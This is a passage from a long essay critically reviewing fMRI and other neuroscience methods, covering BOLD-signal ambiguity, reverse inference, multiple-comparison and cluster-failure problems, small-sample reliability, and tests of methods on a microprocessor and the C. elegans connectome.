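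Inhibition also makes the BOLD signal hard to interpret. In cats, one cluster of brainstem cells is excited by the ear on its own side and inhibited by the other ear. Experimenters deafened the ear that excited the cluster and played a high tone to the other. The tone could then only suppress the cluster's firing, but the cluster used more energy. In experiments on human and monkey visual cortex, inhibition came with a weaker signal. Without knowing the local circuit, a researcher cannot tell from the BOLD signal whether a region is driving an action or holding it back.

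Arousal and attention also affect large numbers of cells at once, and Logothetis thinks they may change the signal more than the sights or sounds under study. Mouse research reported in The Transmitter partly supports him. The researchers found that blood flow reflects more than the overall firing rate of neurons and that arousal has to be taken into account. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) concludes that the method's limits come from the organisation of the brain and from badly designed experiments, so more powerful machines are unlikely to remove them.

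He nevertheless considers fMRI an excellent way to form hypotheses, which scientists should then test with other methods and in animals. Logothetis and Wandell (2004) point out that microscopes and electrodes also reveal only some parts of neural computation. This is a fair defence of fMRI as one instrument among several, but it does not justify treating an activation map as an explanation.

Robert Shulman, a Yale biophysicist who helped to develop magnetic resonance methods for studying metabolism, argued in *Brain Imaging* (2013) that the subtraction discards most of the brain's activity. An awake brain uses energy at a high rate even when the person is lying still, and Shulman's group estimated that most of this energy supports signalling between neurons. Tasks change the total only slightly. In Epp and colleagues' experiment, oxygen use rose by 3.1 per cent in the areas that responded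 positively to arithmetic, so the map showed this increase and left out the activity that was already there. Shulman thought people needed this baseline activity to be conscious and able to act. He also distrusted explanations of the small increase that used words like "attention" or "working memory", as if these named things that a brain region could contain.

The amount of energy a brain process uses does not by itself show how much it matters, though. Turning a steering wheel takes a tiny fraction of the energy that moves a car, but someone investigating how drivers avoid obstacles would be right to study the steering. Shulman's point about the baseline applies more strongly to general autonomy than to a single task. An animal has to stay alert, keep its balance and remain ready to change what it is doing, and much of the activity behind this could be present in both conditions, so subtracting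 one from the other would remove it.

### The 2025 oxygen study and the replies

Epp and colleagues tested whether a stronger BOLD signal means that neurons are using more oxygen, and a weaker one less. They scanned 40 healthy people during mental arithmetic, a simple control task and rest. They also scanned most of them while they recalled events from their own lives. They measured the BOLD signal and blood flow, estimated how much oxygen the tissue extracted, and then calculated oxygen use with Fick's principle.

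In about 40 per cent of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use appeared to move in the opposite direction. When arithmetic was compared with the control task, this applied to 31 per cent of the voxels where the signal rose and 66 per cent of those where it fell. For the memory task, the figures were 12 and 54 per cent. A smaller study of ten people, with voxel sizes matched across the different scans, again gave 40 per cent.

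In some voxels, the BOLD signal rose during the memory task and fell during arithmetic. The rise of 0.32 per cent came with a 3.5 per cent increase in oxygen use, which matches the textbook account. But oxygen use also increased, by 1.7 per cent, when the signal fell by 0.29 per cent. A researcher with only the BOLD signal would have concluded that these voxels became less active during arithmetic. Epp and colleagues think that such tissue meets its extra needs by extracting more oxygen from the blood, without much change in blood flow.

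Researchers in Hamburg, Leipzig and Berkeley then reanalysed the data from 38 of the participants. In *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, they object that Epp and colleagues classified each voxel by its average across the group, regardless of how much individuals differed. If estimates for one voxel range from a 50 per cent fall to a 40 per cent rise, an average of minus 5 per cent is weak evidence of a fall. They also cite a simulation by the neuroscientist Alexander Huth in which the BOLD signal and oxygen use always moved together, but moderate measurement noise made about 40 per cent of voxels look mismatched.

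When the team counted only statistically reliable changes in oxygen use, they could not classify 77.2 per cent of the voxels. The rest split very unevenly:

| Reliable change in oxygen use | Voxels where BOLD rose | Voxels where BOLD fell |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as BOLD | 26.0% | 1.7% |
| Opposite direction | 0.4% | 14.6% |
| None found | 73.6% | 83.7% |

One of the reanalysis's peer reviewers warned against reading too much into the bottom row, because the study may have been too small to detect a change in oxygen use in those voxels. Another asked whether the team's different method of selecting active voxels had lowered the number of mismatches. Chen and colleagues have continued the dispute in a separate response in Nature Neuroscience.

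The claim that 40 per cent of BOLD changes point the wrong way now looks too strong. But the problem with falling signals looks real, because both analyses found it and so did work with other methods. *Task-evoked deactivations* reports that glucose use rose during a card-sorting task in some regions where the BOLD signal stayed the same or fell. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* describes the origins of negative signals as unclear, with evidence for inhibition in some cases and for very large increases in neural activity in others. Rising signals are a more reliable sign of greater energy use, but Logothetis's objection still applies, since inhibition uses energy too.

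### Reasoning backwards from an active region

Even if the signal measured neural activity perfectly, researchers could still misread what the activity was for. Suppose a region that often responds to fear becomes active while people look at photographs. Concluding from this activity that the people were afraid is a reverse inference, which fails if the region also responds to many other things.

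In 2011 a marketing consultant wrote in the New York Times that people literally love their iPhones. His evidence was that a brain region called the insula became active when they saw or heard one. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist who studies brain imaging, and several dozen colleagues replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, so its activity could equally have meant disgust.

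Poldrack had already shown how to calculate the strength of such an inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). He used Broca's area, a region on the left side of the frontal lobe with a long association with speech. Let *A* mean that Broca's area is active and *L* that the person is using language. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *L* once we know *A*:

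P(*L* | *A*) = P(*A* | *L*) × P(*L*) ÷ [P(*A* | *L*) × P(*L*) + P(*A* | not *L*) × P(not *L*)]

He took the numbers from BrainMap, a database of published imaging results:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's area active | 166 | 199 |
| Broca's area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The best-known language area in the brain was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, so P(*A* | *L*) is about 0.19. It was active in 199 of the 2,353 other comparisons, so P(*A* | not *L*) is about 0.085. If a researcher starts out thinking that language is as likely as not, P(*L*) is 0.5, and seeing activity in the area raises that probability to only 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.085), or about 0.69.

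The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Language comparisons made up 27 per cent of the database, and if the researcher starts from that figure instead, the probability of language is 166 ÷ 365, or 45 per cent. Activity in Broca's area multiplies the odds of language by about 2.3 in either case. A researcher who started at even odds would need four independent pieces of evidence this strong to pass 95 per cent.

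These figures depend on how the database's contributors labelled their experiments and on where Poldrack drew the boundary of the region, so a smaller, more selective region might support a stronger inference. Florian Hutzler argued in 2014 that reverse inference is not a fallacy in itself, because researchers know which task they gave people. If only two or three processes are plausible during that task, and a region responds to just one of them, the inference can be strong. This defence works for a well-designed experiment, but not when someone sees a bright patch on a scan and then chooses an explanation from every possible mental process.

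Decoding is a better answer to Poldrack's problem, because it uses the pattern across many voxels instead of activity in one region. In 2008 Kendrick Kay, Thomas Naselaris and colleagues showed two people 1,750 photographs and built a model of how each voxel in their visual cortex responded to features such as edges. The researchers then showed the same people 120 new photographs and used the model to predict the pattern each would produce. By matching the predictions with the measured patterns, they identified the right photograph 92 per cent of the time for one person and 72 per cent for the other, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing.

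In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues decoded language from brain scans. Three people each listened to stories in the scanner for 16 hours, which let the team model how each person's brain responded to the meaning of words. When the person heard a new story, a language model proposed possible wordings, and the decoder kept those whose predicted brain responses best matched the scan. It often recovered the gist, though seldom the exact words. The blood response is so slow that a single scan can reflect more than 20 words, which was a serious obstacle. The decoder worked poorly on people it had not been trained on, and people could defeat it by silently telling themselves a different story.

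These results refute the idea that fMRI signals are meaningless, but they do not show that the researchers know how the brain understands a story. Logothetis had warned that a classifier may separate two patterns of voxels even if the patterns do not come from two distinct populations of neurons. Much of the knowledge of English in Tang's decoder came from the language model. A decoder needs only a reliable relationship between scans and stories, which an engineer can use without knowing what produces it. Kay's experiment comes closer to an explanation because its model contained a specific hypothesis, taken from earlier studies of single neurons, about which visual features each part of the cortex responds to.

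### Whether mental functions have a place

The psychologist William Uttal doubted that most of these maps located anything real. In *The New Phrenology* (2001) he compared brain imaging with reading character from bumps on the skull, as phrenologists did in the nineteenth century. Phrenologists assumed that the mind consisted of faculties such as benevolence and caution, each with its own organ in the brain. Uttal argued that modern researchers make the same assumption about functions such as attention. To find where attention happens, they must first know that it is one thing. But psychologists define such functions largely by the tasks they use to measure them, and the list of functions changes from one decade or theory to the next.

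He added that the brain is so densely interconnected, with so much feedback, that a change in one place may alter what happens everywhere else. The psychologist Richard Gregory had made a similar point about brain damage. If a radio starts to howl when a component is removed, it does not follow that the component's function was to suppress howling. A brain region may likewise be active during a task, or necessary for it, without performing the function the task is named after.

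Logothetis agrees that a mind without parts would have no components to match to the brain, even if the brain itself were modular. But he regards this as a problem for psychology rather than for imaging, and considers it beyond reasonable doubt that scientists can divide the senses and the control of movement into parts and map them. Uttal also accepted that sensory and motor functions have specific locations in the brain. He directed his criticism at higher cognition, including reasoning and decision-making.

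Surgeons rely on maps of the brain areas involved in movement and language. Since the 1930s they have stimulated the exposed cortex of awake patients to find which areas move the hand or interrupt speech, so they can avoid cutting them. Many now also use fMRI to plan the operation. In 2017 the American Academy of Neurology accepted fMRI as an option for finding which side of the brain handles language in certain patients with epilepsy, in place of an invasive test that puts one half of the brain to sleep. The maps are useful for this because they have something to do with function. But a surgeon can use them to decide where not to cut without knowing how the tissue helps produce a sentence.

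Scanning individuals many times has improved the maps further. Researchers usually average scans from many people, which blurs small regions because brains differ. Poldrack had himself scanned about a hundred times over 18 months to see how much detail scans of a single brain could show. In 2023 Evan Gordon, Nico Dosenbach and colleagues used hours of data from each of several people to re-examine the strip of cortex that controls movement. They found that the areas for the foot, hand and mouth alternate with three other areas, which connect to networks for planning and seem to help coordinate the whole body. Textbooks had shown the strip as a continuous map of the body, from the toes to the tongue.

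This discovery is evidence against Uttal's pessimism, since careful scanning corrected a map that had lasted more than eighty years. It also partly supports him, because scientists had still been dividing up the motor strip wrongly even though it was one of the best-studied parts of the brain. Uttal's doubts are more convincing when applied to choosing between goals or deciding when to abandon a plan, which general autonomy also requires, because psychologists have no equally firm list of the parts involved.

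### Where and how

By 2008, Logothetis had counted more than 19,000 papers on fMRI, and about 43 per cent of them tried to locate a function or map the anatomy behind a task. Their results concern where in the brain something happens, but an engineer who wants to borrow from the brain needs to know the procedure it uses, which is the second of Marr's levels of analysis.

A left and a right motor neuron steered the artificial insect home. If one fired 10 times and the other 30, a voxel containing both would register something like the total, 40. It would register the same total if the two rates were reversed and the insect turned the other way. Recording each neuron separately would distinguish these cases. But if someone swapped the two output wires, the insect would turn away from home even though, at that first moment, every neuron was exactly as active as before. The difference is in the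 connections, which a map of activity doesn't show at any resolution.

Researchers can work towards identifying the procedure the neurons carry out by recording activity in many situations, tracing the connections and interfering with individual cells to see what changes. More accurate energy measurements do not replace that work. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) hopes that combining Epp and colleagues' measurements with ordinary scans will lead to brain models based on the energy that information processing actually uses. Such a model could correct a misleading patch on a brain map, but it would not show what the neurons in the patch compute.

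The weaknesses of fMRI are poor evidence that nobody knows how any brain produces behaviour. Scientists worked out the mechanism behind the honeybee's flight home without fMRI, which cannot show any detail inside so small a brain.

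## How reliable brain-imaging findings are

An fMRI finding can also fail more simply, when another team repeats the experiment and does not see the bright patch. In Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher called it a "dirty little secret" that many published findings were unlikely to replicate. Most researchers who have since investigated the problem work with brain scans themselves.

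### Fifty thousand tests at once

A whole-brain scan with 3-millimetre voxels involves about 50,000 statistical tests, one per voxel, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance were at work. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that in early fMRI studies, researchers commonly counted any voxel with a p-value below 0.001 as significant, a threshold fifty times stricter than the usual one in science.

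A significance threshold of 0.001 is still not strict enough when researchers test 50,000 voxels. If no voxel responded to the task and the tests were independent, they should expect 50,000 × 0.001 = 50 false positives. The chance of getting none would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent, a researcher would accept only voxels with a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 50,000, or one in a million. This misses many real effects, because signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so a scan contains far fewer than 50,000 independent results. Other corrections account for this, or allow a small proportion of the coloured voxels to be false positives.

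Bennett, Baird and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), showed that brain scans can produce false signs of activity when researchers don't correct for the number of tests. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They used the 0.001 threshold and ignored any group of fewer than three voxels. The analysis found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. Both disappeared when the researchers made this correction, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 per cent.

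The salmon study showed that noise can produce a convincing patch of apparent brain activity, but it did not measure how many published patches were noise. Bennett and colleagues also counted how often researchers corrected for multiple tests. In five journals from 2008, 347 of 490 studies (71 per cent) had done so, compared with only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018) cites a review of studies from 2007 to 2012, 41 per cent of which reported no formal correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about the problem.

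### When the correction fails

Many researchers test clusters of voxels instead of single ones. Their software selects every voxel above a fairly loose threshold, then checks whether any connected group is larger than chance would be likely to produce. This check relies on an assumption about how far noise extends from one voxel to its neighbours. If the noise extends further than assumed, large clusters will appear by chance more often than the software calculates.

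Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested three popular software packages on scans of 499 healthy people who had rested in the scanner. The researchers invented task timings or divided the people into arbitrary groups, so any "activation" the software found was false. A correct method would have found at least one false cluster in 5 per cent of their 3 million analyses, but with a loose starting threshold of 0.01 the rate could be 50 per cent or more. With a threshold of 0.001 it was much closer to 5 per cent, though usually still above it. Tests of single voxels were, if anything, too cautious.

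A permutation test generally performed much better. It shuffles the labels on the real data thousands of times to measure how large clusters get by chance, so it needs no assumption about how the noise spreads.

News reports concentrated on the worst result, a false-positive rate of 70 per cent. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) points out that this is the chance of finding at least one false cluster, not the share of clusters that are false. A study that found ten real clusters and one false one would count towards the 70 per cent. BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable* adds that 10 to 20 per cent was more typical of the tests researchers commonly use to find the regions active during a task.

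The original paper also said the results called some 40,000 studies into question, which was roughly the entire fMRI literature. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, publicly regretted the figure. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he estimated that 80 per cent of those papers contained original data, 59 per cent of these corrected for multiple tests, 79 per cent of the corrected studies tested clusters, and 24 per cent of the cluster studies used a threshold of 0.01 or looser:

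40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The journal first refused to print a correction, then agreed. Nichols's calculation also implied that about 13,000 studies had not corrected for multiple testing at all, which is arguably more worrying. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) later estimated in *Cluster failure revisited* that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the loose threshold. They recommend great scepticism about clusters that barely pass the test, but think large clusters with very low p-values could survive a better analysis.

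Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the method fails only when researchers choose a loose threshold, and that experts already knew this. Other critics called the invented tasks unrealistic. Eklund and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two invented tasks, varying the timings between people in one version, but the false-positive rates did not fall. Flandin and Friston were right that a stricter threshold removes most of the problem, but thousands of researchers had still used the loose one.

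Strict correction can also hide real effects. Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2019), in *Cluster failure or power failure*, took small samples from groups of nearly 500 people and checked how often a sound cluster test found effects known from the full group. The test detected fewer than 20 per cent of the medium-sized effects. An uncoloured region on a carefully corrected map is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened there.

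### Choosing voxels by the answer

In 2009 the psychologist Edward Vul and his colleagues noticed that some studies linking brain activity to personality or emotion reported correlations that seemed too high to be possible. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and how upset the participants felt when other players excluded them from a game.

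Measurement error limits how high a correlation can normally be:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here means how consistently a measure gives the same result for the same person, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) estimated it at 0.8 for good personality tests and 0.7 for fMRI. With those reliabilities, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if the true correlation between personality and brain activity were perfect.

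They identified 55 articles with correlations of this kind and asked the authors how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had used a circular method. These 28 had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and then used the same data to report the correlation for those voxels. Voxels pass partly because their noise happens to match the measure, so the reported correlation is bound to be too high.

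Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. Some voxels still correlated strongly enough with an equally random personality score to pass their selection threshold. With only ten people, that threshold requires a correlation above about 0.7, so researchers who use this method can report only strong correlations. To show the same mistake outside neuroscience, they compared the temperature at an Alaskan weather station with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. By keeping only the best matches, they obtained a correlation of −0.87, which would be no use to an investor.

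Researchers can correct this problem by using half of the scans to choose the voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. They can also choose a region based on anatomy or a separate experiment before looking at the personality scores.

Matthew Lieberman and two colleagues replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that a search of the whole brain is a valid single test, and that Vul's survey had mistaken researchers' descriptions of how they plotted their results for a second test. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, also thought the criticism overstated. If researchers correct properly for the number of voxels, this defence supports the claim that some correlation exists, but not the claim that it is 0.88.

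Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. He argued that even if researchers avoid the circular calculation, most of the correlations they find by scanning only 15 people will be exaggerated by chance. Much larger studies have since supported him.

### Small samples

The statistical power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. In *Power failure* (2013), Button, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies by taking the combined result of each of 49 meta-analyses as the true effect. The median power was 21 per cent.

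Low statistical power causes researchers to miss real effects and also makes their positive results less trustworthy. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and accept any result with a p-value below 0.05. With 21 per cent power, they detect 42 of the true effects. They also get about 40 false positives from the 800 false hypotheses, so nearly half of their discoveries are wrong. With 80 per cent power, they would detect 160 true effects and still get only about 40 false positives.

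The 21 per cent figure is not specific to fMRI. Button's team separately examined imaging studies that compared the volumes of brain structures, and found a median power of only 8 per cent. The team also found low power in experiments on rats in mazes. *Is Neuroscience Underpowered* (Neuroskeptic, 2017) describes how Camilla Nord and colleagues reanalysed the 730 studies. They found that power varied greatly between fields and was especially low where the combined evidence showed no effect. A single median was therefore a poor description of neuroscience as a whole, although many of the studies were still too small.

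### One dataset, seventy teams

The results of even a large, honest study depend on how researchers process the scans. They have to correct for head movement, blur the images slightly, align different brains and choose a statistical model, and there are several defensible ways to do each.

In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Tom Schonberg, Russell Poldrack and colleagues published a test of how much these choices matter. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) describes. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular feature of the task.

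No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one question, 84 per cent of teams answered yes, and on three others about 94 per cent answered no. On each of the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent answered yes, so a reader of only one team's paper could easily have got the minority answer.

The teams' underlying maps were more alike than their answers. Before they applied a threshold, many teams had similar patterns of stronger and weaker responses across the brain, and when the organisers combined the maps, they found substantial agreement about which regions were active. Part of the disagreement therefore came from converting graded maps into yes-or-no answers. This is a good reason to publish the whole map, as Nichols had already called for in 2016.

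Researchers can also preregister a study, which means publishing their plan before they see the data. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting the one they like best. But the 70 teams all received the hypotheses in advance and still disagreed, so the plan has to specify the analysis as well as the hypothesis. Even a plan that does this can't show that the chosen analysis is the best one.

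### Average brains and individual differences

Maxwell Elliott, Ahmad Hariri and colleagues asked in 2020 whether an fMRI task gives the same person a similar result twice. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from stable differences between people. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports their main result, an average of 0.397 across 90 studies. By a common convention, anything below 0.4 is poor. Elliott and colleagues also examined repeated scans from 11 widely used tasks and found values between 0.07 and 0.49.

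A task can have poor reliability in this sense and still produce a dependable average. Suppose a region's signal rises by 0.40 per cent on average, people's true responses vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.08, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The intraclass correlation is

0.08² ÷ (0.08² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.39

A researcher could not reliably tell from one scan which people respond more strongly. Yet with 25 people, the measured average would usually fall between 0.35 and 0.45 per cent, so the researcher could be confident that the region responds to the task. A task that affects everyone in almost the same way is ideal for finding an average response, but it is bad at distinguishing people because their responses differ so little.

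*The YOUth cohort study* found this pattern in real scans. The group's average map of which brain regions fluctuate together was consistent across sessions, but the average reliability for individuals was only 0.36. For one task, behaviour had a reliability of 0.85, while brain activity reached only about 0.5.

Elliott's team concluded that common fMRI tasks are not suitable for predicting an individual's health or explaining differences between people. Philip Kragel, Tor Wager and colleagues replied in 2021 that reliability depends on what researchers measure, and that patterns across many voxels can be much more reliable than the average activity of one region. Longer scans also improve reliability because random errors partly cancel out, which is why scanning the same few people for many hours has produced such detailed maps of individual brains.

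Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured how strongly differences between brains correlate with differences in cognitive ability and mental health. They combined three datasets with a total of about 50,000 people. In the most carefully cleaned data, from 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01. Only the strongest 1 per cent exceeded 0.06, and the largest correlation that held up in a separate sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people.

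The researchers then drew smaller samples at random to imitate ordinary studies. With 25 people, about the typical size of an imaging study, an estimated correlation could be off by 0.5 in either direction, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same relationship by chance. About 5 per cent of significant results replicated in samples of fewer than 500 people, and 25 per cent did in samples of nearly 2,000. A study would need about 9,500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the strongest 1 per cent of correlations after a strict correction.

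Correcting for multiple tests is the right way to help avoid false positives such as apparent brain activity in a dead salmon, but it makes the problem of exaggerated correlations in small samples worse. In a small sample, a correlation can pass a strict threshold only if it is greatly exaggerated by chance, so the published results are the least likely to replicate. Researchers need both the correction and a large sample.

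Marek and colleagues limited their conclusion to studies of individual differences. They say that 25 people can be enough to map how an average brain is organised, and that small studies work well when researchers compare the same person before and after a treatment or look at the effects of brain damage. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that studies of individual differences can also replicate with fewer people if they combine information from across the brain. Marek's data partly support this, since such a method predicted one measure of intelligence with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection.

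Better study design can also reduce the number of participants needed. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues found in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (2024) that effects became stronger and easier to replicate when researchers chose people who varied more in the characteristic under study, or scanned the same people again later. In 2025 Leon Ooi, Thomas Yeo and colleagues reported in *Nature* that scanning each person for longer can partly make up for having fewer people, and that 30-minute scans were usually better value than 10-minute ones.

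### Whether practice has improved

The statistical tools have improved. By 2018 researchers could run permutation tests with all three packages that Eklund's team had examined. Public archives now hold raw scans and complete statistical maps from many laboratories, and the largest shared datasets contain thousands of people. But in September 2021 the median study in OpenNeuro, one of these archives, still had only 23 participants.

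Sharing data has also brought a new risk. If researchers compare groups whose scans different laboratories processed in different ways, they can mistake the effects of the software for differences between brains. *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* (2025) showed this using data from *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (2025), for which Germani, Fromont and colleagues processed scans from 1,080 people in 24 typical ways and released all the results so that others could study the differences.

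*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, published in August 2025, repeated the many-teams experiment with a related technique that measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. Its 38 teams reached nearly 80 per cent agreement on results for groups, especially where earlier research strongly supported the hypothesis. They agreed less about individuals, though agreement improved with better data.

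Claims about individual differences remain fragile. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, published in April 2026, reports difficulty reproducing an earlier link between personality and brain networks and urges caution, but it does not conclude that no link exists. Behavioural tests can also be a source of error. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely reported the reliability of the behavioural tests they compare with brain activity, and an unreliable test will weaken the correlation however good the scan is.

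Careful imaging researchers can now avoid most of the errors that critics exposed between 2009 and 2022, but readers still can't assume that any given paper has avoided them. Small studies that claim to explain why people differ deserve the most doubt.

### What the critiques mean for the ignorance premise

These results weaken particular claims about human cognition, such as the claim that activity in one brain region explains how hurt people feel by rejection. They support the ignorance premise only to the extent that knowledge of brain mechanisms comes from fMRI, and some of it does not. For example, researchers explained how honeybees find their way home without using fMRI.

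Button's finding applies more widely, because her team's sample included animal experiments. It matters less when the effect is large. If silencing one type of neuron stops every animal from turning left, an experimenter needs only a few animals to be sure of it.

The most damaging results also concern differences between people, which matter little to a robot designer. An engineer who wants to borrow from the brain needs to know what human brains have in common when they guide a hand to a cup. fMRI is most reliable when it measures average responses across people, but it is too slow and coarse to show how neurons produce the movement.

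None of these studies tests whether autonomous robots must wait for an understanding of the brain. Errors in brain maps would not affect an engineer who trains a robot's control policy without them.

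## How much is understood by other methods

Neuroscientists have more precise tools than fMRI, but it is hard to tell whether the data could ever explain the brain, because nobody has a known explanation to check the results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording therefore tried the standard methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

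### Testing the methods on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do its computing. This gave Jonas and Kording a perfect connectome and a simulation in which they could record or disable any part of the chip. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each.

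Computer engineering students learn a good explanation of such a chip. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Registers hold the numbers and adders add them. Adders are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by jamming each in the "on" position, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. Each transistor does a small part of some general job, such as addition, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that those needed only for Donkey Kong are specific to that game. The results would probably change with a different set of games.

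Recording from single transistors was also misleading. Neuroscientists often look for a neuron's tuning, meaning the stimulus or movement that makes it fire most. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the researchers knew that the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. Averaging activity over patches of the chip, much as fMRI does with brain tissue, produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for whether one region influences another found some real connections but missed others.

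Another technique reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. It found the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the chip, but finding them did not reveal how the chip carries out its instructions. The connectome was the most useful data because it made the simulation possible, but a person can run Donkey Kong on the simulation without understanding how the chip works.

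Brains differ from chips in ways that could make these methods work better on brains. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that a damaged chip tends to crash, whereas damage to a brain often changes behaviour only slightly. He describes a study in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. Some fish swam less vigorously, but fish with damage to one area thought to be important for swimming swam more often.

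Benster also notes that Jonas and Kording did not try stimulating small parts of the chip and watching what happened. Someone who did this to single transistors and then to small groups of them could work out the logic gates and eventually the adders. He admits that this would be harder in a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains are different, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has no randomness and only one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. This is a good reply for the methods they tested, though Benster is right that they left out one of the best. Researchers can also practice on other artificial systems. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) recommends disabling several elements at once in networks that have evolved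 to solve a task.

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, think the chip study went wrong earlier, because nobody was playing the games. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would study how the characters move, how the score changes and what the joystick does before looking for the parts responsible. Jonas and Kording partly agree, and write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

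Research on the barn owl shows that starting with a theory can work. An owl locates a sound in the dark partly by comparing when the sound reaches each ear. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a procedure for making this comparison. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of neurons, each of which fires only if both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the neuron that fires is the one whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right. The position of the active neuron gives the direction of the sound.

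Researchers later found much of this arrangement in the owl's brain. Gerbils solve the same problem by a different procedure, so a theory that fits one animal may be wrong for another.

The chip study is good evidence that more data alone will not produce an explanation. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already complained that neuroscientists keep discovering effects without a standard model of how those effects arise. But neither work shows that all brain mechanisms remain unexplained, and the owl's hearing is one that is understood.

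### The worm: a complete map and a poor forecast

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that the map had a major gap in the nerve cord. They thought a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not sufficient.

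In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the signals between its neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, activated one neuron at a time and recorded what the others did. In 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the measured pairs, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through neurons in between.

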